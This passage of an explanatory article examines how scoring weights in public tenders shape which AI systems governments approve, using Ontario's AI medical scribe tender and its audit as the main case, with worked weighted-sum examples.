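# How scoring weights in government AI procurement decide which systems are deployed

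## How governments score bids for AI systems

Governments usually buy artificial intelligence by tender, in which companies submit written offers, or bids, and officials choose among them under rules published beforehand. Under most of these rules, officials score each bid on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. A weight is a criterion's share of the total available points. A buyer who gives price 40% of the points and data security 10% has already done much to decide which product civil servants, patients or benefit claimants will use.

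The UK awarded 521 public contracts for AI in 2025, worth £1.17 billion in total, twice the previous year's spending. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024. These figures come from *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that helps governments improve how they buy. The best documented case of scoring weights applied to an AI product is Ontario's 2024–25 tender for AI scribes, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note.

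### From request to award

The buyer opens a tender by publishing a request for proposals (in Britain, an invitation to tender), which describes what the buyer needs, the contract terms and how officials will judge the bids.

Governments set some conditions as mandatory requirements, which every bid must meet before officials score it. A buyer might require the vendor to keep all data inside the country or carry a certain level of insurance. Officials mark each requirement as met or not met, based on either proof or an attestation, which is a vendor's signed statement that it meets the requirement. Good mandatory requirements for AI are hard to write. India's patent office, which handles about 55,000 applications a year, wanted AI to help process them and required bidders' models to reach 75% accuracy. It did not define accuracy or give bidders historical data for training or testing. The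 office dropped the requirement after bidders objected, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), a toolkit with case studies.

Rated criteria are the qualities that earn a bid points. Dubai's electricity and water utility used seven when it bought a chatbot to answer its senior managers' questions about performance data: technical assessment, AI capability, project governance, deliverables, business value, solution dependency and vendor background. The first two carried the most weight, though the World Economic Forum does not give the percentages. The utility reviewed each bidder's paperwork and a demonstration or prototype, then gave the contract to the highest scorer.

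A small panel of procurement officers and specialists, sometimes with a few future users, usually scores the bids. Each member typically marks every rated criterion on a short scale, such as 0 to 5, and the panel then meets to agree on one score. If every bid gets a 4 on a criterion, that criterion does not affect the ranking, whatever its weight. The UK Government's *Bid evaluation guidance note* (2021), written for earlier procurement rules, advises on weighting and on designing a scoring approach that avoids this problem.

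Price needs less judgement, so buyers often score it by formula. A common formula gives the cheapest bid full marks and every other bid a share of the marks equal to the lowest price divided by its own, so a bid at twice the lowest price gets half marks. This works badly when the job will change along the way, as AI projects tend to. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency hired digital suppliers to work in short stages, and ended up with a model that ranks vehicle-testing garages by risk. The World Economic Forum concludes from the agency's tender that scoring should allow for shifting prices and timelines, and should not rest on the lowest fixed price alone.

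Two kinds of minimum may apply at the end. A pass mark is the lowest total score a bid needs for approval, and a floor is the lowest score it needs on one criterion. The government then makes the award, which is its decision to approve one or more bidders.

### The weighted sum

Write *wᵢ* for the weight of criterion *i* and *sᵢ* for a bid's score on it. Convert every score to a number between 0 and 1, so that 4 out of 5 becomes 0.8, and choose weights that sum to 1. The bid's total is then its weighted sum:

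S = Σ wᵢsᵢ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The total also lies between 0 and 1, and buyers often multiply it by 100 for publication.

In an invented example, a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. It gives correct answers a weight of 0.40, price 0.30, security 0.20 and vendor experience 0.10, and sets the pass mark at 0.70. Three companies bid £100,000, £125,000 and £200,000, which gives them price scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The total for the £125,000 bid (Bid B) is (0.40 × 0.8) + (0.30 × 0.8) + (0.20 × 0.8) + (0.10 × 0.6) = 0.78. The table lists all three bids, with their totals under the city's weights and under two alternatives that move some weight from price to correct answers.

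| | Bid A | Bid B | Bid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Price | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Security | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Vendor experience | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Total: answers 0.40, price 0.30** | 0.73 | **0.78** | 0.77 |
| **Total: answers 0.45, price 0.25** | 0.71 | 0.78 | **0.79** |
| **Total: answers 0.50, price 0.20** | 0.69 | 0.78 | **0.81** |

### One winner or a list of approved suppliers

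If the city wants one chatbot, it makes a single award to the bid with the highest score. Under the city's original weights, Bid B beats Bid C by a hundredth of a point. If the city moves five points of weight from price to correct answers, Bid C wins instead, even though the bids are the same.

Suppose now that the city is buying for forty neighbouring councils and wants to let them choose the product. It sets up an approved-supplier list of pre-qualified vendors from which public bodies may buy. (Ontario calls this a vendor of record arrangement; the nearest thing in Europe is a framework agreement with several suppliers.) Every bid that reaches the pass mark of 0.70 goes on the list. The five-point shift that made Bid B lose the contract doesn't change the list, because all three bids still pass. A ten-point shift removes only Bid A, whose score drops to 0.69.

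In a single award, only the gap between bids counts. For Bids B and C, the gap is Σ wᵢ(sᵢᴮ − sᵢᶜ), the sum of the differences in their scores, each multiplied by its weight. A criterion on which both bids score the same therefore cannot affect which of them wins. Such a criterion can matter a great deal for admission to a list, where each bid must reach a fixed pass mark, because a high score that every vendor gets lowers the average they need on the other criteria. If every vendor gets full marks on a criterion worth 10%, for example, each needs only 0.60 of the remaining 0.90 to reach a pass mark of 0.70, an average of about 67% on everything else.

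A weak bid can also do more harm on a list than in a single award, where it does none if a stronger bid wins. On a list, it has the same official approval as the best product, and any user may pick it because of a low price or a good sales call, so the main concern is the worst bid that passes.

How much the scoring for a list of approved suppliers matters depends on what happens next. Sometimes the public body runs a second, smaller competition among them. Bahrain's Information and eGovernment Authority did something similar for a portal of labour-market information, according to the World Economic Forum. It used a purchasing track with a list of vendors pre-approved on facts about the company, namely its knowledge, finances and links to global technology companies. It then asked for free trial versions of the portal and scored them on users' evaluations and price, with the most weight on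 results and user needs. The top scorer built a complete version at the authority's expense. If that version had fallen short, the authority would have turned to the next-highest scorer. Without a second round, the scoring for the list may be the only time officials compare the products.

### What the law requires of weights

The law in the EU, the UK and Canada lets buyers decide how much weight each criterion gets, but it requires the criteria to be relevant and disclosed to bidders in advance.

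Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, authorities award contracts to the "most economically advantageous tender", which can mean the lowest price or the best ratio of price to quality. The criteria must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, so a buyer may score the security of a chatbot but not the bidder's general corporate policy. The authority must publish the weight of each criterion, either exactly or as a range. It may list the criteria in order of importance instead only if weighting is impossible for objective reasons.

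Spanish tender notices from outside AI show how buyers publish scoring weights. A December 2025 notice in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2025) gave price 40% of the score, the team's experience 7%, its degrees 3% and its official certificates 1%. The remaining 49% covered everything else, including the quality of the technical solution. An earlier notice in the EU's online tender journal (TED, 2024) gave four points for the team's certificates and seven for its experience. Companies can use such figures to decide where to focus their effort before they start writing a bid.

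The UK's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025 and covers most public buyers outside Scotland, replaces the "most economically advantageous tender" with the "most advantageous tender". Criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract and be clear, measurable, specific and proportionate. The buyer must indicate their relative importance, using percentages, a ranking or some other description, and say whether failing a criterion disqualifies a bid.

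Canada's rules come largely from trade agreements. The Canadian Free Trade Agreement of 2017, which binds the federal, provincial and territorial governments, requires tender documents to list all evaluation criteria and, unless price is the only one, their relative importance. Buyers must award the contract solely on those criteria. Conditions for taking part may cover only what a supplier needs to do the work. Canadian courts have also held that a tender can create a contract between the buyer and each compliant bidder, so a buyer who scores on undisclosed criteria risks a claim for damages.

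In all three places, a buyer could in principle lawfully give accuracy 5% or 50% of the points in a medical AI tender, as long as it announced the figure.

### What AI buying guides say about weights

Guides to buying AI systems list many criteria for scoring bids but suggest few weights for them.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2025) draws on more than 50 public-sector practitioners and experts. Its evaluation chapter, *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, suggests eight criteria for an open competition, including problem fit, explainability, data governance, financial value and vendor experience. It gives no weights, pass mark or minimum scores because, as it explains, the criteria depend on the case. This is reasonable, since a tool that translates parking notices and one that sorts emergency calls should not share a set of weights. But the chapter could still have included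 a few worked examples, or a list of criteria on which a buyer should never accept a low score.

The Open Contracting Partnership's advice by type of purchase is more worrying. For an open competition, it tells buyers to evaluate accuracy, reliability and robustness, including a model's known failures. For a small purchase or a framework agreement with several suppliers, it recommends "essential due diligence", which covers standard compliance and security documents, service commitments and transparent costs, but not accuracy. Elsewhere in the chapter, it does mention hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and asks vendors to disclose their models' limitations. Still, the lighter check applies to framework agreements, in which every product that passes gets official approval. That would be reasonable if each public body tested products again before choosing one, but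 the chapter does not require this.

The World Economic Forum's toolkit, ten years younger than most procurement manuals in spirit if not in date, goes slightly further on weights.

The workbook includes questions for buyers about whether their scoring gives "non-trivial weight" to bidders' ethics capabilities and experience, and whether it assigns a score for team diversity. Its risk table has one instruction to change a weight. If the system will serve an area of public interest, the buyer should give more weight to the supplier's description of the problem the system addresses. The workbook gives no percentages, so a buyer who considers 5% non-trivial could give ethics that weight and still follow the advice.

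IEEE, the engineers' professional association, released a standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025, in May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The IEEE Standards Association describes it as a uniform set of definitions and a process model for government buyers. The association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists six processes in the model: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. Separating vendor evaluation from solution evaluation is useful because a solvent, experienced and well-certified company can still offer a product that does the job badly, and a buyer who assesses the two separately is more likely to notice. The separation alone does not settle how much each assessment should count.

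Chile went furthest by making its terms compulsory. ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, wrote standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects with the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and with support from IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*, calls them unprecedented in Latin America. In standard terms of this kind, the agency fixes the administrative parts and the Comptroller General validates them (ChileCompra, 2023). The AI terms date from December 2022, and public bodies had to use them until ChileCompra revoked them in December 2023 to adjust to a new procurement law. A repository entry at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, lists them as no longer in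 force.

Chile's social security regulator used the terms in 2023 to hire vendors for two projects: a model to speed up decisions on medical-leave claims, and an audit of an existing model for mental-health claims. Rodrigo Moya, who managed both projects, said the terms gave more weight to price and competition than to the responsible-AI criteria (Kaye, 2024, *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples with…*). He would have preferred more emphasis on vendors' experience with data protection, bias and explainability. Kaye reports no percentages, and this is one official's view from one agency.

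Moya nonetheless thought that the terms had worked in part. They required suppliers to analyse the impact of their systems and document the results, and they led the agency to spend time on ethical questions it might otherwise have skipped. The winning supplier had to deliver those analyses as part of its work, regardless of how many points ethics had earned in the scoring. The guidance that ChileCompra published in December 2023 covers similar topics but is not binding. Latin America in general still lacks specific, binding rules for buying AI, according to *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial*, a study for Colombia's procurement agency by Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues (2026).

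## The Ontario tender for AI medical note-takers

Ontario's tender for AI scribes is unusual because an auditor has published its scoring weights, the winners' average marks and the errors their products made. Nearly all of this comes from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, which Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, released on 12 May 2026. Her staff read the tender documents, the bids and the evaluators' comments, but did not test any scribes themselves. The government's own evaluators had noted the errors during the tender, before the products were approved.

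### Who designed the tender

The Ministry of Health started the province's AI scribe programme and paid part of its cost. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, designed the tender in consultation with the ministry, Ontario Health (the agency that coordinates the province's health services) and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. Chandi Chandrasena, a family physician and OntarioMD's chief medical officer, said that primary care physicians had helped develop all of the tender's criteria, with input from the Ontario Medical Association and an earlier evaluation of scribes. Chandrasena's account, in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe VOR program created for Ontario doctors* (2025), does not cover who set the weights.

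The tender had two stages. In the first, vendors attested that their products met a set of requirements, including security controls and the ability to generate comprehensive notes. Vendors that did so moved to the second stage, where evaluators scored them on seven rated criteria, which contained 51 requirements and were worth 530 points. The pass mark was 371 points, or 70%. Twenty vendors reached it and went on an approved-supplier list, which took effect on 27 April 2025 for three years, with an option to extend it by one year.

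Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the public page for the list, describes the agency's requirements. A scribe had to transcribe a conversation within 30 seconds, produce detailed notes of the full visit and warn the user if it failed to process part of the conversation. Vendors could not train their models on patient information, even with identifying details removed. As written, these requirements are sensible for a medical product.

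### How Supply Ontario divided the points

The auditor's main table lists some sub-criteria in separate rows, so it shows only 120 points for data privacy and 63 for system security. An appendix to the audit gives the full totals of 130 and 93. The table below groups the sub-criteria under their headings and adds the average share of available points that the 20 approved vendors earned. Percentages are rounded.

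| Rated criterion | Maximum points | Weight | Average score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic presence in Ontario** | 159 | 30% | 136 | 86% |
| **Data privacy and legal controls** | 130 | 25% | 89 | 68% |
| – Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 | 60% |
| – All other privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 | 69% |
| **System security controls** | 93 | 18% | 55 | 59% |
| – SOC 2 Type 2 report | 20 | 4% | 7 | 35% |
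| – Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 | 30% |
| – All other security controls | 63 | 12% | 45 | 71% |
| **Contract negotiation** | 53 | 10% | 47 | 89% |
| **Clinical format** | 47 | 9% | 43 | 91% |
| **Business (interface, onboarding, training, pricing)** | 28 | 5% | 23 | 82% |
| **Accuracy of medical notes** | 20 | 4% | 12 | 60% |
| **Total** | **530** | **100%** | **405** | **76%** |

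Domestic presence covered a vendor's local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership, corporate presence and headquarters. It was worth almost eight times as many points as the accuracy of the notes. A vendor could also earn 53 points, more than twice as many as for accurate notes, by accepting Supply Ontario's standard contract without changes. It lost some of those points for each change it requested.

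Clinical format was mostly about features, such as the choice of note templates and the ability to follow several speakers or work in other languages. It also included whether the vendor monitors and improves the accuracy of its notes over time, but only the 20-point criterion involved reading notes that the product had written.

Price counted for little in the scoring, since it shared 28 points with the interface, onboarding and training. The problems in Ontario therefore did not come from the government buying the cheapest software.

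The Auditor General of Ontario concluded that the tender gave low weights to critical criteria, naming security, accuracy and bias controls. This is plainly true of accuracy and bias controls, which were weighted at 4% and 2%, but only partly true of security. Privacy and security together carried 223 points, or 42% of the total, which is more than domestic presence carried. But the documents that could have backed up a vendor's claims carried few points. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's security controls work as intended, was worth 20 points, and assessments of threats and privacy risks were worth 10. Approved vendors earned only a third of those 30 points on average.

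Supply Ontario set no minimum scores for individual criteria in the second stage. The auditor pointed out that a bidder could score zero on system security, accuracy and bias controls and still reach the pass mark. The audit reports only the approved vendors' average scores, so it does not show whether any of them scored zero on accuracy.

### What the scribes got wrong

The accuracy score was based on one exercise. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes offline, sent back the notes, and attested that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

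All 20 approved products made at least one kind of error. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, including referrals to therapy and blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes included statements that the patient was anxious or that there were "no masses found", though neither had come up in the conversation. A doctor who later read "no masses found" could reasonably assume that somebody had examined the patient for lumps.

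Seventeen of the 20 products missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. Summaries of the audit give the share of products with omissions as either 85% or 30%, depending on which figure they use. The evaluators gave the products an average of 12 out of 20 for this work.

Two recordings are too few to show how often any one scribe makes mistakes. Nobody watched the vendors produce the notes, so a vendor could also have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, or corrected a note by hand. The auditor does not accuse any vendor of doing this, but either practice could only have made a product look better than it was.

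To pass the first stage, vendors had to attest that they met requirements that included generating comprehensive notes. All 20 approved products had passed this stage, but when the evaluators looked at actual notes, 17 of the products had left out important details about mental health.

### Missing documents

The tender asked vendors for security documents or a timeline for when they could provide them. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary documents. Eleven of them submitted no SOC report and neither of the accepted security certificates, ISO 27001 and HITRUST. Five submitted neither a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use, nor a privacy impact assessment, which covers how a company collects, uses and discloses personal information.

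Many vendors may have passed without certificates because they could provide a timeline instead, though the Auditor General of Ontario treats the missing documents as a failure to enforce the tender's requirements. The timeline option is harder to reconcile with what Supply Ontario tells doctors on its page for the list, where it still stated in July 2026 that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A doctor reading this would naturally assume that every product on the list had come with one.

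Where vendors did send a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, meaning controls that had not worked properly. They did not check whether it covered the controls needed for AI. They relied on the vendors' own statements about storing and processing data in Canada.

A biased scribe might, for example, misunderstand patients with certain accents and make more errors in their notes. Here too, Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they guarded against bias but did not ask for test results. The 10 points were therefore for describing a process, and the average score of 6 does not show how the scribes perform for different patients.

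Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors and researchers who use AI scribes, consider this reliance on vendors' own claims the audit's most important finding, ahead of the hallucinations that made headlines. They argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that independent verification matters most because doctors had been assured that the approved products met provincial requirements. They also want the agency to learn from the tender before its next big health purchase, a province-wide medical record system for primary care.

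### Recommendations and replies

The auditor addressed five recommendations to Supply Ontario, most of them with several parts. The agency accepted four and part of the fifth.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Raise the weights of security, privacy, bias and accuracy | Disagrees; considers the combined weight of the mandatory and technical criteria appropriate |
| Set minimum scores for the same criteria | Agrees; will set minimum thresholds in the technical evaluation of future AI systems |
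| Review standards from other jurisdictions and adopt best practices | Agrees; will review guidelines from Ontario's own privacy commissioner |
| Make scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agrees; will work with vendors to find out whether this is feasible in future tenders |
| Obtain security reports from all scribe vendors every year | Agrees; has put annual SOC 2 Type 2 reports into all current contracts |
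| Require a security report or assessment in every software bid and check its contents | Agrees; will assess making these mandatory where feasible, and will evaluate them fully |
| Require evidence of bias testing, or test for bias itself | Agrees; will require test results from vendors |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees; will consider them |

Supply Ontario's one refusal has some merit. When bidders must meet security requirements before they are scored, the weight of a rated criterion understates how much the buyer cares about security. Privacy and security also received 42% of the points, a large share. But the mandatory requirements in this tender relied on attestations, so they were a poor substitute for points. The argument is weakest for accuracy, because accuracy received only 4% of the points and the first stage let through products with serious omissions.

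The agreement to set minimum scores matters more, because a product could no longer pass with a zero on a criterion that has one. Supply Ontario said the new minimums were meant to emphasise security and privacy controls, but did not say in its reply whether accuracy and bias would have them too. A minimum score for security alone would not have addressed the errors of the 12 products that recorded the wrong drug.

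Several of the other agreements are noncommittal. For example, the auditor asked for mandatory live demonstrations, but the response was only "will consider". Most of the commitments also apply only to future tenders, with the annual security reports as the main exception. In the replies, Supply Ontario does not commit to retesting the 20 approved products.

England's approach is stricter. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and health professionals to use only scribes registered with the national medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. In Canada, federal medical device rules generally don't cover scribes, as a participant noted at a June 2026 meeting reported in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). That leaves more of the checking to buyers such as Supply Ontario.

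### Clinician review and the age of the products

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded to the audit by saying that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions and treatment. According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, Crawford also stressed that the errors occurred in testing, not in real use, and that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week.

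Every product in the auditor's count of errors went on the approved list, even though the point of testing products before approval is to act on the results. The notes containing the errors harmed nobody, because the patients were simulated.

Clinician review is a better defence. Bolu Ogunyemi, the president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares it to checking notes written by a medical student. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, reviews every note and has caught a scribe writing that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. Glauser (2026) interviewed both for *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, in which doctors describe scribes as accurate when combined with review. Some doctors repeat key details aloud or spell out drug names to help the software.

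How far a doctor's review makes up for a weak product depends on the type of error. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug has a good chance of noticing the wrong name in the note. A missing detail about the patient's mental health is easier to overlook, because there is nothing on the page to correct. OntarioMD told doctors to check their notes, but the scribes did not have to include a sign-off step for doctors to confirm that they had. When Spence noticed that her own doctor was using a scribe, she asked the doctor to look over the transcript afterwards.

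Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written on AI in Canadian healthcare, criticized the audit in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He argued that hallucinations in scribes from 2024 are not news, that every serious deployment assumes clinician review, and that the audit covers the tender without considering current use. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, made the same point to Glauser about the scribes' age.

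They are almost certainly right that newer scribes do better, so the error counts are a poor guide to how well a scribe would work for a doctor in December 2026. The counts are still good evidence about the scoring, because the evaluators saw these notes when they marked the bids and could deduct at most 20 of 530 points for them. A three-year approval based on one test also looks odd for software that is improving this quickly, because rapid changes can make it worse in some respects as well as better. The C.D. Howe Institute concludes that public bodies need to evaluate scribes regularly.

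Falk also described the policy choice as one between formally governing scribes and pushing doctors back to unmanaged consumer tools. The audit gives an example of the harm an unmanaged tool can do. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool belonging to a former staff member of an Ontario hospital recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A list with weak checks may well be safer than no list, as long as doctors know how weak the checks were.

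### What happened after approval

Doctors do not have to use the list and can buy a scribe from any vendor or go without one. When the list opened, it came with no funding, only the promise of lower prices through group buying. Each clinic that uses the list chooses from the approved products itself, with advice from OntarioMD, and officials do not run a second competition.

By June 2026 roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians were using an AI scribe, according to a spokesperson for the health minister. The spokesperson knew of no reports of patient harm and said that patients must consent. *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news*, by Giancola and Vescera, does not break this figure down by product, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 use a scribe from the list. The absence of known harm is somewhat reassuring, but if a missing detail in a note led to worse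 treatment months later, it could be hard to trace that back to the scribe.

Supply Ontario promoted the list with more confidence than its checks justified. In February 2026, three months before the audit came out, its *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) offered clinicians a "safe, secure, and vetted tool" that met provincial requirements for data security and privacy.

The website of ADGScribe, one of the vetted products, carried testimonials from two doctors. Giancola and Vescera could not find either doctor registered to practise anywhere in Canada, and they found the doctors' photographs elsewhere online under different names. The company did not answer the reporters' questions. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic in the provincial legislature, called for Supply Ontario to restart the process and make every vendor apply again.

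Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, drew on Ontario's early work and on efforts in British Columbia and Nova Scotia for its scribe programme. It departed from Ontario's approach by having outside advisers take part in testing the products and watch live demonstrations. The programme offered free one-year licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians called the tool valuable and about 80% reported a significant drop in mental load, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. Live demonstrations did not prevent the programme from launching at this scale.

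Ontario's list has meanwhile grown from 20 vendors to 29. An earlier version of the Supply Ontario page shows that by December 2025 SpeechMD and Scrubs Co-Pilot were no longer on the list, which left 18 of the original vendors. In January 2026 Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply and barred existing ones from doing so, so the original vendors did not have to compete again. The invitation gave no details of how Supply Ontario would score the new bids. By July 2026 the list had the same 18 vendors and 11 new ones.

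Spence presented the audit's findings on scribes again at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting in June 2026. Her annual report of 1 December 2026 is more than 500 pages long, and the highlights Freeman (2026) chose in *Ontario’s auditor general has released her latest report. Here are the highlights* concern subway routes, animal welfare, government advertising and vaccination. Her office normally checks on its recommendations after two years and again after five, so the first check on the scribe tender would be due in May 2028, a few weeks after the approved-supplier list is set to expire.

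## Why a weighted sum lets strengths offset a failure

In a weighted sum, a point counts the same whichever criterion it comes from. A vendor that loses 20 points because its notes are inaccurate can regain them by having its head office in a preferred province. Decision analysts use the term "compensation" for high scores on some criteria offsetting a low score on another.

Buyers often want a product's strengths to offset its weaknesses. A city can sensibly pay a little more for a chatbot that gives better answers, or accept a clumsy interface in return for better security. Offsetting becomes a problem when a low score means that the product does not do its job.

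### Exchange rates between criteria

The weights determine how much a bid must gain on one criterion to make up for a loss on another. With scores between 0 and 1, a drop of *d* on criterion *i* lowers the total by *wᵢd*. An extra *wᵢd*/*wⱼ* on criterion *j* restores the total. The ratio *wᵢ*/*wⱼ* is therefore the number of units a bid must gain on *j* to make up for losing one unit on *i*.

For the city's housing chatbot, correct answers had a weight of 0.40 and price had a weight of 0.30, so the rate was 4/3. A bid could offset a loss of 0.3 on correct answers with a gain of 0.4 on price. In Ontario's tender for AI scribes, the rate between accuracy and domestic presence was 20/159, or about 0.13. A scribe that scored zero for the accuracy of its notes could make up the entire loss with about an eighth of the available points for domestic presence.

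Buyers can easily set such rates without meaning to. Inexperienced analysts often ask people how important each criterion sounds and turn the answers into weights. The Government Analysis Function's guide for British civil servants, *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), notes that this is common and rejects the practice. The reason, given in the textbook *Evaluation and Decision Models* by Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, is that a weight has no meaning until people know what a unit on each scale stands for. Accuracy deserves little weight if a score of zero means one spelling mistake, but a lot if it means the wrong drug. An official who would never accept the wrong drug in return for a Toronto address can still approve weights that allow that trade.

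### How low a score the pass mark allows

Let *T* be the pass mark, as a share of the total points. A bid that scores zero on criterion *i* can earn at most 1 − *wᵢ* from everything else. It can therefore still pass whenever

1 − *wᵢ* ≥ *T*, or equivalently *wᵢ* ≤ 1 − *T*.

With a pass mark of 70%, a bid can score zero on one or more criteria and still pass, as long as those criteria carry no more than 30% of the total weight.

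A criterion with more weight than this does force every bid to earn something on it. Even with full marks elsewhere, the bid must satisfy *wᵢsᵢ* + (1 − *wᵢ*) ≥ *T*, which gives

*sᵢ* ≥ (*T* − 1 + *wᵢ*)/*wᵢ*.

Giving accuracy more weight raises the minimum accuracy score a bid needs to pass, but that minimum can stay low. If accuracy carries 40% of the weight and the pass mark is 70%, a bid with full marks on everything else can pass with (0.70 − 1 + 0.40)/0.40 = 25% of the accuracy points. At a weight of 50%, it needs 40% of them.

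Rearranging the formula gives the weight needed to guarantee a minimum score *f*, which is (1 − *T*)/(1 − *f*). With a 70% pass mark, a buyer who wants every approved product to earn at least 60% of the accuracy points must give accuracy 0.30/0.40 = 75% of the weight, leaving 25% for security, privacy, price and everything else. No more than three criteria can each carry over 30% of the weight, so at this pass mark a buyer with four essential requirements cannot protect them all in this way.

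Raising the pass mark does not help much either. For a criterion with 4% of the weight, a zero guarantees rejection only if the pass mark is above 96%.

### Zero scores in the Ontario tender

Ontario's pass mark was 371 out of 530, so a vendor could lose 159 points and still pass. The table shows what happens to a bid that scores zero on one or more criteria. For comparison, the last column gives the average approved vendor's share of the points available on the other criteria. The figures are calculated from point totals and averages published by the Auditor General of Ontario.

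| Zero on | Points left | Share of these needed to pass | Share the average approved vendor earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias controls (10) | 520 | 71% | 77% |
| Accuracy (20) | 510 | 73% | 77% |
| System security (93) | 437 | 85% | 80% |
| Security, accuracy and bias controls (123) | 407 | 91% | 82% |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias (130) | 400 | 93% | 79% |
| Domestic presence (159) | 371 | 100% | 73% |

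The auditor is correct that a bidder with zeros on security, accuracy and bias controls could still have been approved. Such a bidder could earn up to 407 points, 36 more than it needed. But it would have needed 91% of those points, and the average approved vendor earned 82%, so the example is a little far-fetched.

A zero on accuracy alone is much easier to offset, because it raises the share a vendor needs on everything else only from 70% to 73%. The average approved vendor had 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, and would have passed by 22 points without those 12. If it had also lost its 6 points for bias controls, it would still have passed with 387. Some approved vendors must have scored below the average, and one close to the pass mark could have failed without its accuracy points.

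A mandatory accuracy test would have removed a vendor with worthless notes before anyone added up its points, but vendors only had to provide an attestation in the first stage.

Domestic presence worked differently because it was worth 159 points, exactly the most a vendor could lose without being rejected. A vendor with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else, including flawless notes and a contract without a single amendment. In practice, a zero on domestic presence meant rejection, while a zero on any of the other six criteria did not. Accuracy would have needed at least 160 points, eight times what it had, for a zero to guarantee rejection.

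### When only one vendor wins

A single award needs no pass mark, but a vendor can still win it with a bad product. Suppose a province wants one AI scribe for all its clinics and receives four bids. It scores each bid out of 100 on locality (presence in the province), paperwork (compliance documents), accuracy, and everything else. The vendors and their scores are invented. The last two columns give each vendor's total under two sets of weights, which are listed in the same order as the criteria.

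| Vendor | Locality | Paperwork | Other | Accuracy | Total: 30/35/25/10 | Total: 10/25/25/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 20 | **83.5** | 60.5 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 63.5 | **80** |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 64 | 68.5 |
| D | 90 | 30 | 90 | 85 | 68.5 | 73 |

Under the first set of weights, A wins easily even though its notes are the worst of the four. It loses 7.5 points to B by trailing by 75 on accuracy, but gains 24 from its lead of 80 on locality and 3.5 from its lead of 10 on paperwork, so it finishes 20 points ahead of B. A would still have won if it had scored zero for accuracy and its three rivals had all produced perfect notes.

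If the province gives accuracy 40% of the weight, B wins with a score of 80 and A comes last. Better weights can therefore fix an award like this one, so a buyer who cares about accuracy should start with the weights.

Whether the new weights fix the problem depends on who else bids. A fifth vendor with 55 for accuracy and full marks on everything else would score 82 under them and beat B. The quality of the vendor's paperwork has little to do with whether a province wants a scribe that earns barely half the accuracy points.

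### A balanced bid that no weights can select

Sometimes no choice of weights will select the only usable bid. Suppose a buyer scores three bids on accuracy and security. The first scores 100 for accuracy and 0 for security, so it gives perfect answers but leaks everybody's data. The second scores 0 for accuracy and 100 for security, so it is perfectly secure but always wrong. The third scores 45 on both and is mediocre, but it is the only one a public body could conceivably deploy.

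Let *w* be the weight on accuracy and 1 − *w* the weight on security. The three bids then score 100*w*, 100(1 − *w*) and 45. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the two lopsided bids always scores at least 50 and beats the balanced bid.

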